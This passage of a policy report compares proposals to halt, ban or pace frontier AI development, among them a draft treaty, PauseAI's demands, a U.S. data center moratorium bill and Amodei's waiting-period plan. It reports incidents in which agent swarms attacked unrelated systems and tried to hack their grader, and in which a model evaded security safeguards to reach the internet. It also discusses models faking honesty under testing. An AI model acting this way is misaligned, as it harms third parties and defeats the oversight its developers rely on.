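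The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The main purpose of the halt is to give researchers time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

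- Alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems in their field.
- Experts agree that their methods will work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI.
- A development project under global monitoring is ready to proceed cautiously.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

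The first condition may be hard to satisfy in a useful way. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people could no longer recover from a failure. During the halt, researchers would mostly work with much weaker systems, so years of success might be weak evidence that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Dean Ball raised a similar problem with the 2025 statement. The agency could approve larger training runs for safety tests, which would help, but each one would bring back some of the danger the halt is supposed to prevent.

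Ending the halt could also be politically difficult, because either the United States or China could block it. The draft gives the two countries control of the agreement through an executive council that acts by consensus. All members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

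LessWrong readers debated whether the draft has an exit plan in a discussion under *New report*. One commenter thought the draft had as much of an exit plan as a rival proposal, because it creates an international body that can change the rules. The commenter also addressed the worry that the world might pause for 30 years and then develop superintelligence too quickly, replying that governments able to choose their pace could still choose a slow one later. The commenter accepted that this might fail if the political situation changed by then, which seems quite likely.

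### Introducing it in stages

No government is ready to sign this agreement, and Scher and colleagues don't expect one to do so soon. They sketch a possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also begin tracking AI chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, share confidential information about their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs.
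3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. The world builds superintelligence using what they have learned.

Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until it is safe, and they hope humanity will eventually benefit from it. The sixth stage puts them closer to Bengio than to people who never want superintelligence.

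MIRI thinks political support for a halt could appear suddenly, perhaps after an alarming accident or once politicians understand the risks better. It argues that many policies seem politically impossible until shortly before governments adopt them. This is true of some policies, but many others never become possible.

### What they concede

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would have major drawbacks. People would miss out on benefits from AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose trade or military secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. Scher and colleagues also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that some AI researchers might lose their jobs.

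The agreement could also fail after the world had made these sacrifices, if a country refused to join or built superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who feared a secret project might have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. They still prefer the agreement because they think the current race is more dangerous.

### Whether the halt could wait

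An alternative to halting now is to let development continue and stop when the danger becomes clearer. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025) describes one such plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Governments would agree in advance to pause AI if their safety institutes found that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Until then, people would keep the benefits of progress, and a finding from an official institute might persuade governments that ignore campaigners' warnings.

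Scher and colleagues reply that no one can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments might wait too long. They add that waiting would make a halt harder to enforce, because more chips would be in circulation and governments might build secret data centers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals that would keep open the option of a later halt. But it recommends against waiting, arguing that the situation is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late.

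The case for a full halt depends heavily on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or in a large jump. If the first worrying model is only slightly dangerous, an institute can test it and governments can stop the next one, but if a single training run takes AI from harmless to catastrophic, the test will come too late. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind modern chatbots, saved as much computing as about two years of ordinary progress. Efficiency can therefore improve suddenly, although a jump of that size wouldn't necessarily turn a safe model into a catastrophic one.

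Their point about enforcement has become stronger. In August 2025 they wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By November 2026, on METR's account, AI was already speeding up AI research. A halt that began now would probably have to restrict how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues regard as much more invasive than restricting training. This supports their warning about delay, but it also means their draft may no longer be strict enough to do what they want.

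The MIRI plan also involves some waiting, since its first three stages would let companies keep training larger models while the two governments built trust and tested inspections. Supporters of a conditional treaty could begin with many of the same steps. The main difference is that a conditional treaty would halt development only after evidence of danger emerged, while the MIRI plan would require only political support.

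### Whether AI could solve alignment first

Another objection is that the halt could be short, or unnecessary, if AI systems did the alignment research themselves. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this idea but later disbanded it. Anthropic's Alignment Science team is still working on the idea.

Scher and colleagues have two main doubts about relying on the first AGIs to solve alignment. These AGIs might not be good enough at research to solve it quickly, and building more capable ones to do so would mean taking the risk that alignment research is meant to remove. The early AGIs might also be misaligned, in which case their developers would need a way to get honest, useful work from systems with other goals. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

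This reply shows why nobody should be confident in the plan, but it is less convincing as an argument that the plan couldn't work. A system might be excellent at finding flaws in other people's proposals without being able to take over the world. People also don't have to trust a researcher whose work they can check. For example, a simple program can verify a mathematical proof produced by an AI.

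The results of much alignment research are hard to check. Suppose an AI proposes a training method that makes a small model more honest. The method might work equally well on a larger model, or the larger model might learn to appear honest when it detects that it is being tested. People would have to decide whether to rely on the method before they could be sure it worked. Scher and colleagues are right to worry about this, but human researchers would face the same problem at the end of a long halt.

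The halt would still allow researchers to use existing models as assistants. The disagreement is about whether to build better ones, and the answer depends on how much more they would contribute and how much more dangerous they would be. Scher and colleagues discuss this briefly without settling it, and refer readers to longer debates elsewhere.

### PauseAI's demands

PauseAI, a campaign group with an organized presence in more than 15 countries, wants a similar halt but puts more of its effort into building public support. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (Da Rui and Fournes, 2026) describes the group's main demand as a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. PauseAI's ultimate goal is narrower. It wants no one to build superintelligence until people know how to keep it safe and under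 control, and it would support a different policy if that seemed more likely to achieve this.

The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee their safety. It would cover any general model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities its developer expected to exceed GPT-4's. The February 2025 version (PauseAI, 2025) used a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, instead of the comparison with GPT-4. Both versions exempt narrow AI, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images.

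PauseAI would set a compute limit ten times as high as MIRI's but would regulate models more heavily after training. An international agency would have to approve each deployment and could refuse if a model had dangerous capabilities. PauseAI also accepts that alignment may turn out to be impossible, in which case its proposal would permanently ban training the systems it covers.

The April 2026 revision, PauseAI (2026), adds a veto. Even if scientists learned to build superhuman AI safely, a large enough group of countries could block its deployment or object to the values and instructions its developers had given it. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the British group's work, explains that the veto would give countries that feared missing out on the benefits a strong bargaining position. It might make smaller countries more willing to sign, but it could also keep a safe and useful system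 out of use if governments couldn't agree on how to share the benefits. PauseAI UK generally leaves detailed treaty text to organizations such as MIRI.

At its protests, PauseAI asks for more immediate steps. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched through London in February 2026 to demand that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Five days earlier, PauseAI had organized a demonstration in Brussels urging the European Union to open treaty negotiations.

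Da Rui and Fournes think that a campaign needs one clear demand and that a pause is simple enough to organize people around. Supporters of a superintelligence-only ban make a similar claim about their own demand. The London march was the largest protest yet to focus on AI risk, but 300 people is a small turnout in a city of about nine million.

### The data center moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would instead slow AI down by stopping companies from building or upgrading data centers. It wouldn't directly restrict what companies do in the data centers they already have.

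The bill defines an AI data center very broadly. One part of the definition covers any site that people use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The other part covers sites with a capacity of more than 20 megawatts if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid to cool their hardware. This second part doesn't mention AI, so a large new supercomputer for weather forecasting could easily meet it.

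As a result, the bill and a frontier halt would each stop some projects that the other would allow.

| | Scher and colleagues | PauseAI | U.S. Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a much larger chatbot in an existing data center | Unlawful | Unlawful unless its safety can be guaranteed | Lawful |
| Training a cancer-imaging model in an existing data center | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
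| Building a large supercomputer for weather forecasting | Lawful under monitoring | Lawful | Unlawful |

A company could still make its models more capable by using its existing chips for longer or by finding better algorithms. In Scher and colleagues' view, the moratorium would therefore slow the race to superintelligence but wouldn't stop it. It would also affect people who only want to use AI, since companies would have trouble adding capacity as demand for their existing models grew.

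The conditions for ending the moratorium have little to do with superintelligence, and someone concerned only about extinction would have no reason to ask for most of them. Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers couldn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and nearby communities would have to be able to reject them. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

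The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the sponsors want to slow AI so that democracy has "a chance to catch up". The Senate bill quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in its findings, and would require safety reviews to consider "the future of humanity". The summary in the Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) omits that phrase and refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability". The House version had nine cosponsors when she introduced it in June. When the two lawmakers first presented the legislation in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

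## The case for slowing the frontier without a ban

During 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI began to ask for what they called pacing, a weaker measure than a halt. Companies would keep training more capable models, but more slowly, so that safety work could keep up.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the signatories. They wanted the option to slow down later but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. They wanted international support because they thought competition would stop any one company or country from slowing down alone.

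### Amodei's plan

The best-known argument for pacing comes from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes at the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of models.

Amodei also cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is more speculative than his account of the incident, partly because defenders will have better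 AI too.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
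3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for model testing, published risk reports and independent evaluation. The September essay went further by treating the speed of progress itself as a risk.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He gives no end date. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

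He didn't support a pause in 2023 because he thinks researchers would have learned little from the models of that time about how to control more capable ones. Those models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By this reasoning, pacing has an advantage over a long halt, because alignment researchers would keep getting new models to study.

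In his March 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguished between safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. In these terms, a ban, a halt and pacing are all forms of capability restraint. Amodei's evaluators would contribute to risk evaluation, and the time gained by restraint would go to safety progress. Restraint would achieve much less if companies spent that time on products instead, or if nobody could tell when a model had become dangerous.

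### How rivals and the White House responded

Sam Altman answered the September essay within a day or so. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, but he didn't commit OpenAI to any particular speed. Elon Musk also responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

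Demis Hassabis supported something less specific. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement, named him in *Pacing the Frontier* among the AI leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. That was two months before Amodei published his plan, so Hassabis wasn't endorsing that plan.

President Trump was much less receptive. On September 13 he blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation, but gave no specifics and said he didn't want to lose the US advantage over China. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported his view that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

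Two weeks later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". It was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

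Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But audits and board oversight don't limit how fast a company improves its models, so the White House had adopted the least restrictive part of his plan and made it optional.

### The waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, describes what a US law might contain. The law would require companies to assess new models for risks, submit them to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

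The most novel proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. But he doesn't want to ban the routine work AI already does in AI research, such as writing code to filter data. He suggests a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer.

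If a company finished training such a model on March 1, it couldn't use the model to develop a better one until some time between April 30 and May 30. Under the rule, the company could still sell the model or study its safety in the meantime, and it could keep using older models to help with the research.

Someone would have to check that employees weren't using the new model for forbidden work, which could be difficult. For example, an engineer might ask it to fix a program that both serves customers and runs training experiments. Embedded evaluators would be better placed than outside inspectors to notice this, but they would still have to decide what counts as improving a future model.

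Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that this was much shorter than the period Amodei recommended, and attributed the difference to investor pressure and competition. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the waiting period.

The company also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It moved over 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

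Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has a competing plan for slowing AI, so he has some interest in showing that Amodei's falls short. By his estimate, with a 60- to 90-day wait, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

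He found that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They could both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

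Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, and the longer ones are based on the generous assumption that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. Even so, they are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. To gain that much time, the agency would have to make the waiting period much longer or the government would have to block some models outright.

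### Earlier promises to stop

Before anyone used the word "pacing", AI companies had promised to stop if their safeguards fell behind. In a statement about the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said more than 16 frontier companies had committed to follow safety and security plans. It described its own Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, as the first of its kind, and said governments should make sure companies were open about how they carried out such plans.

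*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a way for companies to pause together. A developer would pause some of its research whenever one of its models failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would then pause related work until they had adequate precautions.

A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every major new model, whether or not it has failed a test, which is useful if the tests are unreliable. But a fixed period could end before researchers had solved a serious problem. Amodei would therefore keep a conditional rule as well. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he called for blocking models that reach certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This would turn the companies' old promise into a legal requirement.

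For now, the promise depends on the companies' judgment. In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a much harder condition to meet than safeguards falling behind on one model. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until its safeguards improve is closer to the original idea.

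OpenAI also delayed training, in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay.

Pacing and the two kinds of pause differ most clearly in how they start and end. The table uses Amodei's plan, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty as examples.

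| | Pacing | Superintelligence-only ban | Frontier halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | A company trains a more capable model, or its safeguards fall behind | Governments adopt the ban | The treaty takes effect |
| Who decides | The company for now, or a government agency under Amodei's proposed law | Scientists and the public, though the statement doesn't explain how | A council in which the United States and China can each block a decision |
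| What ends it | The waiting period runs out, or the safeguards improve | Scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe, and the public supports building it | The council agrees to lift the limits |

### Whether pacing only delays superintelligence

Under pacing, development continues by default. Amodei would rule out one route to superintelligence, in which AI improves itself without people understanding what it is doing, but not superintelligence itself.

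Altman and Greg Brockman went a little further on the day of Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. So OpenAI's proposal wouldn't rule out superintelligence either. It might allow a system somewhat better than the best human scientists while forbidding one far beyond them, at least until the limit rose.

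Critics who want a halt find this inadequate. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes a newsletter about AI risk, had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He wanted the driver to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 rather than 50. In a case he considered, where six more generations of models would lead to a critical level of capability, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks.

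Lifland welcomed the waiting period, but he thinks the risk will stay high without many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than make them prove each model is safe, partly because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about individual models.

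Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, thinks Anthropic is still racing to build it. Amodei argues that a company with good safety practices puts pressure on others to match them, and that this works best when the company is in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a leading company also encourages its rivals to race. He doesn't think Anthropic's standards are high enough to make up for this.

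Amodei answers that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. If he is right, a year or two of extra safety work might be enough, and an indefinite halt would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. But much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and the two essays offer more assertion than evidence that it is manageable. Even someone who shares Häggström's view could support a waiting period as a first step, because it would let companies and regulators practice slowing down.

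### Whether companies can pace themselves

A different criticism is that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to decide. Dave Karpf, who often criticizes technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. The sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion.

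Karpf also questioned Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator a company invites in can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

The November essay answers part of this. Amodei now wants a law that makes evaluators compulsory and lets the government block dangerous models. He also says companies that comply should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness, and that states should generally be free to pass stricter laws. These proposals go beyond self-regulation. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, and Anthropic's choice of 14 days is a good example of what Karpf was worried about.

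Slowing down is also a sacrifice for Anthropic. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that moving researchers from capabilities to safety was another sacrifice. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though many other things can move a share price in a day.

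Anthropic could accept an industry-wide slowdown more easily than a unilateral one. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that is ahead might therefore support pacing partly to preserve its lead. That motive is a reason for regulators to be careful about letting the leading companies write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad for everyone else.

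### What slower progress would cost

Pacing would also delay useful products that a superintelligence-only ban would allow. A hospital might have to wait for a better general-purpose assistant because the developer's security wasn't good enough, even if the hospital's use of it would be harmless.

Amodei gives one of the strongest reasons to worry about slowing down. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a delay of a year or two could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. He accepts the delay because he thinks the risks of going too fast are worse, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

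How much people would lose depends on how a government slows AI development. Holding back a finished model keeps it from everyone who could have used it safely. A waiting period before a company can use a new model for AI research is better targeted, since customers could use the model in the meantime, though later models would still be delayed.

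## The case against both kinds of pause

Amodei would slow AI down but not stop it. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Many opponents of a pause agree with him that very powerful AI is close and could do enormous good. Others oppose a pause because they think superintelligence isn't coming, at least not from today's methods. The two groups often oppose the same bills, but their arguments are hard to combine, because banning superintelligence takes nothing away from anyone if nobody can build it.

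### Lost innovation and speculative harm

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, attacked the Sanders-Casar bill on the day the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, wrote in the statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He called these benefits tangible and many of the worst dangers speculative, and added that China would keep developing AI anyway. He wanted safety research to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress.

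Castro (2025) also objects to a ban on superintelligence alone. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, he argues that governments should audit high-risk systems and monitor incidents instead of outlawing "the advancement of knowledge itself".

Writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, have opposed pauses since the 2023 letter. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) suggested that people most needed a pause on "dystopian AI thinking". In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) traces calls for a permanent ban to people on both left and right being averse to the risk and disruption of a dynamic economy. He may be right about some supporters' motives, but superintelligence could be dangerous whatever their motives are. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) wants AI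 leaders to look for solutions inside their own companies rather than pass the problem to politicians. Her objection applies to Amodei's proposed law as much as to a ban.

The libertarian Cato Institute has published a more detailed argument. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) examines the incidents that Sanders cited in a letter asking AI companies to pause. At Anthropic and Meta, testers accidentally gave models access to the internet, and Anthropic's model then treated real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño blames the testers rather than the models. He takes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident more seriously because the model carried out a more complex attack than its testers had intended, but he thinks the right response is to build better test environments.

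Londoño also thinks a pause would hurt defenders of computer systems. Attackers can make up for a weaker model by adding people, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead. If those models stopped improving, attackers would eventually catch up.

Sanders had also cited new viruses that a Stanford team made with the help of AI. Londoño points out that these viruses infect bacteria and could help treat drug-resistant infections. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI could help someone design a virus deadly to people, but that the same AI could help others develop a vaccine against it.

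Londoño is right that a badly configured test isn't evidence of a hostile machine. But testers will keep making mistakes, and those mistakes will do more damage as models get better at hacking. Vaccines may also come too late, because a virus can spread around the world while factories are still making the first doses.

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a more general reply to people who call the danger speculative. He asks what opponents of restraint would do if humanity could survive only by slowing down. If they admit that this might realistically happen, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". Opponents can avoid this conclusion by denying that any such scenario is realistic. Calling the risk speculative falls short of that denial, since it only means that nobody knows how large the risk is.

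Marcus shares some of Castro's concerns. He thinks the Sanders-Casar bill focuses too much on hypothetical risks and too little on current ones, and he dislikes a permanent ban that only Congress could undo. But he recommends wording by Aguirre as a better model. It would let developers keep building narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they could control it. Until a developer did so, the rule would work much like a frontier halt. Marcus therefore objects to the bill's permanence more than to a halt.

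The loss of innovation is a much stronger objection to a frontier halt than to a superintelligence-only ban. Castro's examples in 2025 were breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research that existing AI was already helping to produce. A superintelligence-only ban would allow those AI systems and better ones, so to object to it on these grounds, he needs to show that the ban would spread to ordinary AI or that the largest benefits require superintelligence. The defenders in Londoño's argument would also keep getting stronger models under the narrower ban. A frontier halt would stop their models from improving, but it would stop the attackers' models from improving as well if every country took part.

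The objection that the harm is speculative applies to both policies, because supporters of both fear much the same catastrophe. But pausing all AI development would require people to give up more to avoid it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate about superintelligence starts from a mistaken view of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should think of AI as a tool like electricity or the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, even if it changes the world as those technologies did.

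Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, because each stage has its own speed limit. A company might train a model that can summarize medical records, for example. Another company then has to turn it into a product that works with hospital software, and the hospital has to test the product, train its staff and satisfy regulators.

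"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. It calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and rejects scenarios in which AI suddenly races ahead. It presents this future as the median outcome, without assigning it a probability.

In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Resilience means a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explained why they prefer resilience to restricting AI. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the labor market slowly. But Thompson thinks AI's dangerous abilities emerge unpredictably, and that this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling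 products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for a hospital or a bank to adopt it. But they don't think governments can keep dangerous abilities scarce. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly worked because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the basic techniques of AI are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread by a few months, they argue, governments should urgently use that time to prepare. A society that relied only on restrictions would be vulnerable as soon as someone found a much cheaper way to train a model.

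Their main example of resilience is cybersecurity. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer as a result. In biology, companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

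The two authors don't expect the change to be painless. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defenses, and the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They suspect this is why restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive.

Resilience is a good policy, and supporters of a ban have no reason to oppose it. But most of the measures in the May essay deal with people who misuse AI and would be far less useful if a superintelligence took control. A city can recover from a cyberattack that closes its hospitals for a week because people are still in charge and can fix the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no such superintelligence is coming. They warn that drastic policies would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. But relying on resilience could also be disastrous if it doesn't. A government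 would most want to know how likely that is, and they don't give a probability.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, is blunter about the technology. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible. He thinks that making language models larger won't be nearly enough and that developers would need many more key inventions. AI companies reply that their models will make the missing inventions. Newport dismisses this as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s without engaging with the technical details.

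Evidence from 2026 partly supports these skeptics. In May, Thompson and his two critics agreed that the US economy looked much as it would with any other general-purpose technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

But early signs of recursive self-improvement would appear inside AI companies before they appeared in the economy as a whole. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without most of the delays that a hospital faces. METR's November estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress is therefore some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The Hugging Face incident also weakens the assumption that people will stay in control of AI agents without any new breakthroughs.

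METR's estimate is a bigger problem for Newport. AI is already speeding up the search for better methods, so Newport could be right that many inventions are missing and still be wrong about how long they will take. The estimate doesn't show that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, because people still direct the research and METR was measuring performance on well-specified tasks.

Although he doesn't believe in superintelligence, he wants governments to intervene because he thinks the leading companies' obsession with it makes them reckless. He blames that obsession for the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. He points out that the AI systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with large language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't stall AI in general. Supporters of a frontier halt say much the same about their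 own proposal.

If these skeptics are right, a frontier halt would be a serious mistake, because it would hold back useful products to prevent something that was never going to happen. A superintelligence-only ban would be pointless but nearly harmless, as long as its definition of superintelligence didn't cover ordinary models.

### Whether progress would restart or jump

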